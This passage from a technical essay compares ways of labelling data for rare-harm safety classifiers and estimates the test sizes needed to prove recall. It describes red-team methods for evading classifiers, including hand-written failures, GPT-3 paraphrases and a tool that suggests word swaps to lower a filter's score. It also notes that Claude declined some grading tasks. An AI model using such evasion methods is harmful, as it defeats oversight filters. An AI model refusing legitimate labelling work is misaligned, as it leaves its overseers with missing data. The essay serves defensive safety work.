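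If the harmful examples fill $k$ separate stretches and the target error is $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs at most $k + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ searches. With five stretches and a target error of 0.005%, the limit is 19. Beygelzimer and colleagues designed the algorithm to use few searches because they expect a search to cost more than a label in most applications.

Their limit on ordinary labels is less useful for planning. It grows as $k^3\log(1/\varepsilon) + k^2\log^3(1/\varepsilon)$, which comes to tens of thousands of labels for the same five stretches even without constants and smaller factors. Binary search from one known message in each stretch would take about 200, so the formula is best read as describing how the number of labels grows.

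The analysis assumes that the person always finds a counterexample if one exists. This is a demanding assumption for a moderator with a search engine, and if the moderator finds nothing, the algorithm treats the failed search as proof that no counterexample exists. Proving that no harmful region remains is a separate problem that requires its own labels. The person must also choose clear-cut cases, because the algorithm treats a counterexample's label as certainly correct. This requirement is easier to meet, since people searching for mistakes can skip ambiguous cases.

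### Giving every example some chance of selection

Specialists in active learning have a reply to the four-group example that does not require people to search. The learner got stuck because examples far from its cut-off had no chance of selection. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) instead selects each example at random, with a probability $p$ that depends on how useful its label looks. A person labels each selected example, which then counts in training with weight $1/p$. An example with a one in ten chance of selection therefore counts ten times, standing in for about nine similar examples that nobody labelled.

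After $T$ examples, the estimated error of a classifier $h$ is

$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t), y_t),$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 if a person labelled example $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $h(x_t)$ when the true label is $y_t$. On average this equals the true error, however unevenly the program selects. If $p$ never falls below some fixed level above zero, the learner eventually reaches the best classifier available to it.

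In the four-group example, suppose the program sees 10,000 examples and each has at least a 10% chance of being selected for labeling. People label about 50 of the 500 examples in the second group, each with a weight of 10, so together they count as about 500. The cut-off in the third group now has an estimated error of about 5%, compared with about 2.5% for the better cut-off, so the learner switches to the better one.

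The price is extra labels and noisier estimates. When the lowest probability is $p_{\min}$, the 2009 paper guarantees only that the learner needs at most $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary training, which is 200 times as many for a minimum of 10%. This is a worst case, and the paper's recommended way of choosing $p$ has a much better guarantee. For rare harm, though, the labels spent on messages that look safe are a heavy cost under any rule with a fixed minimum. The classifier in the million-message example left 990,000 messages unflagged. If all of them get the minimum chance and the 40 threats are among them, the costs are as follows:

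| Minimum chance of selection | Labels spent on unflagged messages | Chance of labelling at least one of the 40 threats | Weight of each threat found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 98.5% | 10 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 33% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 4% | 1,000 |

At a 1% sampling rate, two runs in three would contain no threats. In the others, threats would usually be overcounted, because a single one with weight 100 would represent a group of 40. The average over many runs is right, but a developer has only one run. Within the region that looks safe, the method is random sampling at a low rate, so it doesn't find rare groups any faster.

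Langford's lecture describes a later rule that sets no fixed minimum on the probability that people label an example. The program compares the estimated error of the best classifier overall with that of the best classifier that gives the example the opposite label. If the two errors are close, people always label the example. Otherwise, the probability shrinks as more data come in. It never reaches zero, but it is lowest for the examples on which the learner is most confident, and those include the cases it confidently misses.

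Hsu and Langford, in *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, describe an algorithm of this type as competitive with supervised learning wherever supervised learning works. This improves on uncertainty sampling, which falls short of supervised learning on an example with four groups of points on a line. But matching supervised learning is of limited help where harm is rare, because ordinary training on a few thousand random labels would not find the 40 threats either.

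The 2009 experiments used easy, balanced data. On 2,000 handwritten digits, half threes and half fives, the learner matched ordinary training with fewer than a third of the labels. A second version, with decision trees and a 10% minimum, used 65.6% of the labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford also proved a limit on how many labels any active learner can save. If the best available classifier has an error of $\eta$, then on some problems an active learner needs on the order of $\eta T$ labels to match ordinary training with $T$ labels. At an error of 1%, active learning can reduce the labels needed on such a problem by at most a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

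Langford, who worked on both methods, presents importance weighting as the general scheme and search as the solution for rare classes. That division seems right to me in theory, and the practical evidence mostly supports it.

### Guided search for objectionable web pages

Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, compared search with active learning while working at AdSafe Media. The company rated web pages so advertisers could keep their ads away from pornography, hate speech and similar content. Depending on the category, between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable.

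Attenberg and Provost used six sets of text with milder imbalance. Two came from the company. One had 35,000 pages, with about one adult page for every 20 others, and the other had 55,000 pages, with about one page on guns or explosives for every 150 others. The rest were public data on topics such as science and games. In guided search, people look for equal numbers of examples of each class, with no help from the model. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random example of the rare class above a random example of the common one.

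Guided search improved the classifiers much faster than uncertainty sampling, which usually beat random selection. When Attenberg and Provost varied the ratio of other pages to science pages from 5 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1, uncertainty sampling got worse as science pages became rarer. At 10,000 to 1, neither uncertainty sampling nor random selection could reliably find even one science page in 10,000 labels.

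One of Attenberg and Provost's charts shows these confident misses. On a set of newsgroup posts, uncertainty sampling did well at first and then stopped improving for a long stretch. After every round, they tracked where the model ranked each post of the rare class. Whole groups of these posts stayed among those the model confidently placed in the common class, and their ranks hardly changed. The classifier improved again only after the program had used up the less certain posts and started selecting from these groups. Some groups had still not been sampled even when the AUC was very high. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection in Silcock and Löwe's 2026 work on religious hate speech, possibly for a similar reason.

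Search costs more than labelling in some settings and less in others. On the newsgroup posts, search and uncertainty sampling gave the same improvement for the money when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. Attenberg and Provost could buy several hundred pages of a rare class from online workers at about twice the price of a label. They also tried search first, then switched to uncertainty sampling when the gains from search levelled off. At the eight-to-one price, this combination reached an AUC in the high 0.90s for much less money than either method alone. The company used a mixture of the two in its own work.

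The main weakness of these experiments is that a program simulated the searching by drawing at random from examples that people had already labelled as belonging to the class. A random draw includes each kind of hate speech in proportion to how common it is, whereas a person with a search engine finds the kinds that come to mind. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this and say the simulation could overstate or understate the benefit of searching, since searchers might also pick unusually informative examples. It probably overstated the variety of examples that people would find, and variety is what matters for confident misses. Attenberg and Provost suggest tools that steer people away from cases the model already recognises.

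They also warn that when developers filter data by keyword to make a class less rare, and filter the test data the same way, the test will not reveal the kinds of example that the filter leaves out.

In *Learning Rare Category Classifiers on a Tight Labeling Budget* (2021), Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues tackle a similar problem with images. They start with as few as five examples of a rare category and a pool in which 99.9% of the images are something else. People label images to find more examples of the category, while the model supplies the negative examples through pseudo-labels, which are model-assigned labels that training treats as human ones. Mullapudi and colleagues report significantly better accuracy than earlier methods for the same labelling effort.

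This makes sense at such a low base rate, because labeling a random image negative is correct 999 times in 1,000. But if the 40 threats resemble nothing that people have found so far, the model may label them harmless and then train on those wrong labels, which would make it more confident in them.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the most thorough attempt to find a safety classifier's failures by hand, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The team chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them, and treated a single miss as a catastrophe.

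The stories were fan fiction. To get enough injuries for the first training set, the team picked passages with hand-written rules, for example the word "sliced" near a weapon and away from food such as bread. Then they attacked the classifier in three ways, training a new one after each:

- Contractors wrote stories by hand that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these stories, and the team kept the paraphrases that got past the classifier.
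- Contractors rewrote violent passages with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

People labelled all the results, including the paraphrases. These are the numbers of labelled passages, with the share that contained an injury:

| Source | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 166,210 (10%) | 102,297 (5%) | 100,033 (2.4%) |
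| Written by hand | 1,492 (46%) | 253 (47%) | |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 (21%) | 1,734 (23%) | |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 (62%) | 1,513 (67%) | 1,584 (84%) |

That is more than 390,000 labelled passages in all. To make the comparison fair, Ziegler and colleagues trained every classifier on 166,210 of them, removing one ordinary passage for each adversarial one they added. The final classifier had 18,910 adversarial passages, or 11% of its training set. Any improvement therefore came from better use of the same number of labels, and the project gives no evidence that search reduces the number needed. The adversarial labels probably took longer to produce, since somebody had to write many of the passages first.

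Contractors took longer to find new failures in the final classifier than in the original. With the tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The failures also became milder. The worst in a sample of ten from the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final one only hinted that somebody's father had died.

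On ordinary stories, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the test set, a recall of 99.9%. Recall was this high partly because the threshold was very low. Both classifiers blocked any continuation that scored above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. This was acceptable for stories because the language model could write another sentence and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be useless.

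The classifiers missed too few passages for the test to detect a modest improvement. People had labelled 100,033 passages at least twice each, and the best and worst of the four classifiers differed by one miss. The time needed to find a failure was a more sensitive measure, but it depends on who is looking. Redwood's researchers used the same tool as the contractors but different tactics, and they found blatant injuries that the contractors had not. The contractors who tested the final classifier also used the same kind of attack that had supplied some of its training data, so part of the gain may come from the classifier learning their habits. A team that wants to find unsuspected kinds of harm should probably employ people who think differently from one another.

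Labels on the failures were also less reliable. Two people disagreed about 0.4% of the ordinary test passages and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. People who push a classifier's score as low as possible tend to find borderline cases, and training on these does less to help the classifier catch the obvious dangers it misses.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt later discussed the project in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris says that it went "kind of surprisingly badly". He says the methods made the classifier only somewhat more robust, and the first announcement made the results sound better than they were. Redwood published a correction. Shlegeris also asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether the paper had helped with constitutional classifiers, the company's filters against attempts to extract forbidden answers, and learned that it had not influenced them much.

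Some of this is a judgement on how Redwood ran the project, which Shlegeris thinks should have been shorter and published sooner. The basic method of hiring people to break a classifier and training on what they find has held up better, and Shlegeris points out that real attackers don't get a tool that shows them which words to change. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to write the adversarial examples but gave up, partly because its attempts were too similar. Greenblatt says developers now use language models for much more of this work and rely less on contractors.

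## The view that models can supply most of the labels

A more radical way to save human labels is to let language models do the labelling, as Greenblatt's remark about them replacing contractors suggests. A large model's training data covers most known kinds of harm, so the model can often classify a message without labelled examples for the task. On this view, people should write the rules, settle the hard cases and check samples, and models should do the rest.

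This also answers part of the argument for search. A small classifier is likely to miss threats in a dialect that its seed set lacks, but a large model trained on text in that dialect may recognise them straight away.

Developers have tried four main ways of using models to supply most of the labels. The model can apply a written policy directly, write the training examples, label the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people, or write variations on examples selected by active learning.

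### Models that apply a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and output a verdict. A conventional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum that wants to catch posts about cheating can write down its rule without having to label examples.

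The method still relied on human labels. OpenAI developed it in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and trained the tool's model by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. The method needs fewer human labels because it reuses those judgements for policies that the experts never saw.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives an F1 of 82.9% for the larger model on the moderation data that Markov and colleagues released in 2022, and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real queries to an open-source chatbot. It doesn't give recall separately. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 82.9% would mean missing about 17% of the harmful items. On a harder internal test, the model had to label each input correctly under several policies at once and managed this 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. (This is less bad than it sounds.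 With five policies and independent mistakes, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.)

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a reasoning model, and that the reasoning is slow and uses a lot of compute. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. The reasoner never sees a message that the small classifier misses, so the whole system's recall can't exceed that of the small, conventionally trained classifier. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful messages that reach it, the two together catch about 90%.

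A policy-reading model also needs a threshold. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested a model called Shieldstral on the rules of the social network Bluesky. Shieldstral scored each post on ten questions, one for each type of harm, and the post was treated as safe if every score fell below the default threshold of 0.5. Using the default takes no labels, but a developer who wants 95% recall can't tell whether 0.5 achieves it without labelling some posts.

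Models can even write the policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a short human description of a domain, searches the web repeatedly, and organises what it finds into rules. In several domains, small models did about as well with these rules as with policy sections written by experts.

### Synthetic training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained filters, mostly on text that Claude wrote, to block attempts to extract forbidden answers. People first write a constitution, which lists the kinds of content the filter should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and forbid, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes many prompts and answers of each kind, so every example comes with its label. The developers translate the examples into other languages and rewrite them in the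 style of known attacks. They also add harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

On 10,000 attack prompts, the share that got through fell from 86% for an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.4% with the filters. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later version refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic.

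The low refusal rates come from real conversations, but the 4.4% does not, because the 10,000 attacks were themselves synthetic. They show that the filter catches the kinds of attack that the developers could think of and a model could write. (People who attacked the filters in a public demonstration found others that worked.)

In a related project, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used synthetic data in place of human labels for training. They trained detectors for questions about biological weapons on about 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, all written by Claude. Nobody had to search real traffic for such questions, which is a big advantage when they almost never occur. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, some disguised in ways that did not appear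 in the training data, and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system.

Synthetic data can fail by being too uniform or too unlike real messages. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) tackles uniformity by using 74 open models as writers. Each writes pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless but similar in wording, so that the classifier can't rely on suspicious words alone. *Fence* (2026) aims for realism by having one model write examples and a second try to tell them from real ones. Neither technique produces examples of a kind of harm that is missing from both the written definitions and the real examples.

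Some developers have models write the examples and other models label them. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation model for the gaming platform Roblox, trained on 384,000 examples from public datasets and the team's own synthetic data. Language models judged which synthetic exchanges broke the rules. The team calibrated these judges against GPT-4o, which had a recall of 90.4% and a false-alarm rate of 9.3% compared with human experts.

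Those error rates may be tolerable in a synthetic set where harm is common, but they are far too high for the million-message pool. The judge would correctly label about 904 messages as harmful and wrongly label about 93,000 more, so fewer than 1% of its harmful labels would be right. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate is probably lower on everyday messages than on test cases about safety, and newer models are better judges. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half of a model's harmful labels wrong at a base rate of 0.1%, as Pinterest's *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* points out.

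### Pseudo-labels for the confident cases

Another way to save labels is to start with a small human-labelled set and let the classifier label the rest of the pool as it learns. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025) tested several versions of this. In the simplest, FixMatch, the classifier predicts a label for a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled text. If its confidence is above a threshold, that prediction becomes the training label for a heavily altered copy of the same text.

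Dinută and colleagues had language models make the altered copies by replacing the suspicious words in a prompt with others that kept the same intent. They trained on prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset, and tested on 1,696 other prompts from it and on two outside datasets. The table shows F1 for harmful prompts, with results for MultiMatch, a more elaborate relative of FixMatch:

| Human labels | Pseudo-labels | WildGuard | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis 2.0 |
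|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| 200 | Yes | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 |
| 2,000 | No | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| 2,000 | Yes | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |
| 77,000 | No | 0.870 | | |

With 2,000 labels, adding pseudo-labels closed two-thirds of the remaining gap to the classifier trained on 77,000 labels. But on OpenAI's data, pseudo-labels lowered F1 from 0.659 to 0.585. All the unlabelled prompts came from WildGuard, and Dinută and colleagues suggest that more varied prompts might have helped. Pseudo-labelling may also have reinforced patterns that work only on WildGuard.

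The 2,000 labelled prompts were also split evenly between harmful and harmless, which the team could arrange because WildGuard was already labelled. In a pool where 0.1% of prompts are harmful, finding 1,000 harmful ones by random labelling would take about a million labels.

*General Hazard Detection*, the 2026 study of construction sites, warehouses and traffic, asks a model about each image with two different prompts. People label the image if the answers disagree or the model's confidence is low. Otherwise the model's label stands, which saves human labels but means that no one checks the image if the model confidently gives the same wrong answer to both prompts. If a confidently labelled image looks unlike the human-labelled examples with that label, the program gives it less weight in training. This can reduce the effect of a wrong label but doesn't correct it.

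### Active learning that directs what a model writes

Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, combined active learning with synthetic data. They collected about 14,000 Reddit posts from forums related to five sensitive topics: self-harm, emergencies, and medical, legal and financial advice. They clustered the posts by program and, from each cluster, selected those for which a small classifier's predictions had the highest entropy. A person labelled each selected post, and GPT-3.5 wrote five variations of it that were meant to keep the same label.

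After five rounds, generating variations had turned 100 human-labelled posts into 600 training examples. Trained on these and 150 starting labels, the best of the five classifiers tested reached a macro-F1 of 71.5% on 2,700 human-labelled posts. It reached 66.0% with randomly chosen posts and the same number of variations. The deliberately chosen posts gave 64.3% without variations, so choosing the posts and generating variations both helped.

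The set chosen this way contained 30 examples of emergencies, compared with 12 in the random set. Each chosen post had five variations, so the sets contained about five and two real emergency posts respectively. The model only wrote variations of rare posts that had already been chosen. Emergencies also made up 3% of the test set, which is far from rare by the standards of moderation. A current model would write better variations than GPT-3.5, but it would still need to be given the original post.

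### Probably approximately correct labels

All these methods leave developers to trust the model's labels or to check them informally. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, offer a guarantee. The developers choose an error limit $\varepsilon$ and an accepted chance of failure $\alpha$, and the procedure mixes human and model labels so that

$$\Pr\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\tilde Y_i \ne Y_i\} \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

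where $n$ is the size of the pool, $Y_i$ is the label an expert would give to example $i$, and $\tilde Y_i$ is the label it ends up with. In words, the share of wrong labels is very likely to be below the limit.

1. The model labels every example in the pool and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a small random sample.
3. Let $L(u)$ be the share of all examples that the model gets wrong with an uncertainty of $u$ or less. For every possible cut-off $u$, the developers use the sample to calculate an upper confidence bound $\hat L(u)$, which is at least as large as $L(u)$ with probability $1-\alpha$.
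4. They set the cut-off at the lowest uncertainty score for which $\hat L(u)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$.
5. Experts label every example at or above the cut-off, and the model's labels stand for the rest.

Suppose experts label 1,000 random examples and find 20 mistakes the model made with an uncertainty of 0.3 or less. The estimate of $L(0.3)$ is 2%, with a standard 95% upper bound of about 2.7%. If the limit is 5%, the cut-off can be higher than 0.3.

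The procedure may calculate thousands of these bounds, and each has a 5% chance of being too low, so some almost certainly will be. Candès and colleagues show that only one of them has to hold, so the bounds don't need the widening that statisticians would normally apply. As the cut-off rises, $L(u)$ can only grow, so there is a first point $u^*$ at which the true error exceeds the limit. Any cut-off up to $u^*$ is safe, because people then label everything from $u^*$ upwards. The error can exceed the limit only if the procedure sets the cut-off above $u^*$. For that to happen, the bound at $u^*$ must be below the limit when the true error is above it, which has a probability of at most $\alpha$.

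The guarantee also holds when the uncertainty scores are bad. Poor scores only make people label more.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text datasets that experts had already labelled. GPT-4o supplied the labels and stated its own confidence in each, and the error limit was 5%. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times:

| Task | Error of GPT-4o alone | Expert labels saved | Error in all but the worst 5% of runs |
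|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

People still labelled at least 72% of the text, so these savings are modest for the view that models can supply most of the labels. GPT-4o's accuracy only partly explains this. On ImageNet photographs, an image model with a 21.7% error rate saved 60% of the labels, because its uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did.

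Better scores help with text too. Candès and colleagues trained a program to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to predict how uncertain the chosen label was, which raised the saving on political bias to 42%. Training the program requires its own small set of expert labels. Both language models are now old, and current ones would probably save more.

Skipping the guarantee can save more labels, but the error may exceed the limit. A fixed rule that sent people only the texts where the model's stated uncertainty was 10% or more saved 50% of the labels on misinformation, but its error was 7.1%, which was over the limit. On political bias, the same rule stayed under the limit and saved more labels than the guaranteed method. A developer needs expert labels to tell whether the rule will stay under the limit.

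### What the guarantee allows when harm is rare

A limit on the error rate has the same problem as accuracy when harmful messages are rare. A 1% limit allows 10,000 mistakes in the million-message pool, so a model could mark all 1,000 harmful messages safe and still be well within the limit.

The procedure would probably accept those labels after very little checking. Suppose experts label 500 random messages. The 95% upper bound on the error is about 0.6% if the sample contains no harmful messages and just under 1% if it contains one. There is a 91% chance that it contains at most one. In that case the bound stays below the limit at every cut-off, so people label no more messages, and the dataset comes with a guarantee even though almost all of its harmful messages are marked safe.

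Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit a different error, the expected share of mistakes among the model labels that developers accept. Their method compares the uncertainty of each label with that of known mistakes in a set of $n$ expert-labelled examples, of which the model got $n_0$ wrong. A label gets a low p-value if it is more certain than nearly all those mistakes. With $m$ labels to judge, sorted by p-value, and an error target of $\alpha$, the method accepts the largest number $j$ for which

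$$\hat p_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha\, j\,(n+1)}{m\,(n_0+1)}.$$

This worked well on mathematics problems, where 4.72% of the accepted labels were wrong at a target of 5%, compared with 11.32% for a rival method. The method has the same weakness on rare harm. With 1,000 expert labels and a target of 1%, the right-hand side for the whole pool is $10.01/(n_0+1)$. A p-value is never above 1, so the method accepts every label unless the experts find at least ten mistakes. If the model marks everything safe, the experts will find about one mistake in 1,000 random messages, and the method will accept every label.

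An obvious fix is to count only missed harms. Candès and colleagues' method also works with other measures of error, so developers could score a label 1 if an expert would call the message harmful and the model marks it safe, and 0 otherwise. For 99% recall, the final labels can miss at most 10 of the 1,000 harmful messages. That is one miss per 100,000 messages, so $\varepsilon$ has to be 0.001%.

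Checking such a low limit takes a very large sample. If experts label $m$ messages drawn uniformly at random and find no misses, the 95% upper bound on their share of all messages is about $3/m$. Lowering that bound to 0.001% takes about 300,000 expert labels. The sample would include about 300 harmful messages, nearly the same as the 299 needed to test 99% recall directly.

Even 300,000 labels may not be enough. If the model's true recall is 99.5%, it misses five messages in the pool, and the chance that the sample contains none of them is only 22%. If the sample does contain one, the bound rises above the limit at that message's uncertainty score, and people must label every message with that score or higher. That could be nearly the whole pool if the model was confident in its mistake, because the score would then be low.

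This is still cheaper than labelling a million messages, and the sample doesn't grow with the pool. With 100 million messages and the same base rate, the sample would be only 0.3% of the pool. A very large platform might pay for that many labels, but this doesn't help a team that hoped to manage with a few hundred. Developers also need to know the base rate to set $\varepsilon$, and if harm is half as common as they think, the sample has to be twice as large.

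Candès and colleagues allow uneven sampling, so experts could concentrate on the messages that look suspicious. This would reduce the number of expert labels needed if the model's misses are among those messages. But experts would then sample least from the harmful messages that the model confidently labels harmless, and importance weighting has the same problem.

### Mistakes that the labelling model passes on

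A labelling model's mistakes harm a classifier most when they follow a pattern. If the model misses one threat in ten at random, the classifier can still learn what threats look like from the other nine. But if the model marks every threat in some dialect as safe, the classifier will probably learn to do the same.

Some mistakes do follow a pattern. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people marked 46 Bengali social media posts as hateful, and the language models missed 80% of them on average. They also missed 75% of the sarcastic posts. The paper attributes this to a tendency to choose the default label when the meaning is implicit or depends on context. The sample is small, but the result fits Kirk and colleagues' warning about hints and coded language.

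Checking the data with more models can make this worse. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a panel of language models to judge each training example by majority vote, and removes examples labelled unsafe that the panel doesn't recognise as unsafe. This removes bad labels, but also the examples that could have taught the classifier something the panel didn't know.

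A vote among models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the same annotation task with a Llama model and a Gemma model, and both did worst on the same class. The paper suggests a shared cause, since both models had the same instructions, documents and reference labels. If the written policy is unclear about some kind of harm, switching to another model may not help.

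The experiment most relevant to confident misses had mixed results. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared TikTok hate speech classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on 25,000 model labels. Those trained on model labels achieved better recall, and one set did so with about as many false alarms. But all of them were also more confident in their wrong answers. The average probability assigned to a wrong answer was 0.63 to 0.70 with human labels and 0.69 to 0.80 with labels from the two main model annotators.

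These figures combine misses with false alarms, so they don't show that confident misses became more common. But a moderation team that reviews low-confidence cases would see fewer of the mistakes. That may well be an acceptable tradeoff for fewer misses, as long as the team also checks messages the classifier labels with high confidence.

Testing does not reveal the problem when a model also labels the test data. Suppose the labelling model recognises 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages in the pool, and the classifier learns to catch 891 of those and none of the others. A test with the model's labels would show 99% recall, but the true recall is 89%.

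Google has used models at every stage in filtering ads that become offensive next to a particular search. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large Gemini model, the teacher, on human labels. The teacher then labelled billions of pairs of searches and ads, and a small student model learned from those labels alone. In a live experiment, the student cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the old filter, with no increase in false alarms. A third model, also based on Gemini, judged the results.

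Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a different design from the teacher to reduce the errors they share. A separate test set with human labels provides better evidence than the live experiment. On that set, the student's area under the precision-recall curve was more than double the old filter's. So the improvement is real, but the 80% could be too high if the teacher and judge miss the same ads.

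Two models from the same company can make some different mistakes. Anthropic found that a probe on Claude's internal activations and a separate classifier each caught things the other missed, and it now uses both. Cunningham and colleagues saw hints of the same effect when they put a detector that uses little compute in front of one that uses more, though mostly in false alarms. However, the 2,500 prompts from human attackers in their test included only those whose answers an output classifier had flagged as harmful, so the test left out attacks that classifier missed.

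Models can also refuse to label. During Anthropic's public demonstration, Claude graded whether attackers had obtained harmful answers. It declined to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. A labelling program that treated a refusal as "not harmful" would mislabel some of the worst examples.

Human labellers also make mistakes. When Google's experts and the judging model disagreed about borderline ads, a panel of policy specialists sided with the model more often than with the experts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes how people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In its experiment on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled cases were positive. Labellers missed fewer of these when they got feedback on practice cases that were half positive and half negative.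 A team that pays people to read thousands of messages a model has marked safe should probably add known harmful ones to help them miss fewer rare cases.

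## The view that a guarantee has its own label cost

Active learning, search and model labelling all reduce the number of human labels used in training. Some statisticians and safety engineers argue that none of them reduces the number needed to show that the classifier works. That number depends on the recall developers want to show and how confident they want to be, not on the size of the training set. A filter trained on 400 labels can therefore need several hundred thousand labels for testing.

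### The zero-miss rule

Suppose developers want to show that a filter catches at least 99% of harmful messages. They take harmful messages at random from real traffic and check whether the filter catches each one. A filter with a recall of 99% catches $n$ in a row with probability $0.99^n$, and a worse filter does so less often. For 95% confidence, that probability has to be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

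The filter must therefore catch 299 harmful messages out of 299. For any recall $R$ and accepted chance of error $\delta$, the number of harmful messages it must catch without a miss is $\ln\delta/\ln R$, rounded up. At 95% confidence and high recall, this is close to $3/(1-R)$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

Manufacturers use the same formula. In an example from Quality Digest, 59 samples without a failure show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of a product's units are good.

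A factory can take any 59 parts off the line, but a safety team doesn't know which messages are harmful until somebody has read them. If people label messages at random, they need about $n/b$ labels to find $n$ harmful ones at a base rate of $b$:

| Recall to show with 95% confidence | Harmful messages needed, with no misses | Random labels at a base rate of 0.1% | Random labels at a base rate of 0.03% |
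|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 29,000 | 97,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 59,000 | 197,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 299,000 | 997,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 | 9,983,000 |

The lower base rate is about the same as the rate of threatening hate in OpenAI's random samples. If a message takes ten seconds to label, 299,000 labels take about 830 hours, or five months of one person's working time. A large company could pay for that once, but it would be much harder to pay for it every time the policy changes, or for content that only experts can judge.

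Redwood Research's 100,033 test passages could have shown a recall of at least about 99.9% if the classifier had missed no injuries, but only because 2.4% of the passages contained them. At a base rate of 0.1%, a test set of that size would contain about 100 harmful examples, enough to show a recall of at least 97% if the classifier missed none.

The zero-miss rule gives the smallest test a filter can pass, but a good filter will often fail it. A filter with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 harmful messages, and one with 99.9% has a 74% chance. Developers can allow some misses if they use more harmful messages: 473 for one miss, or 628 for two. Giving the 99.5% filter an 80% chance of passing would take roughly 1,950 harmful messages, with up to 12 misses allowed. At a base rate of 0.1%, developers would have to label about two million messages to find that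 many. They must also fix the size of the test in advance, because adding messages after each miss until the filter passes lowers the confidence below 95%.

### When the examples resemble each other

The rule assumes that the harmful messages are independent draws. Test sets often contain families of similar prompts, and a filter that catches one member of a family will probably catch the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by

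$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

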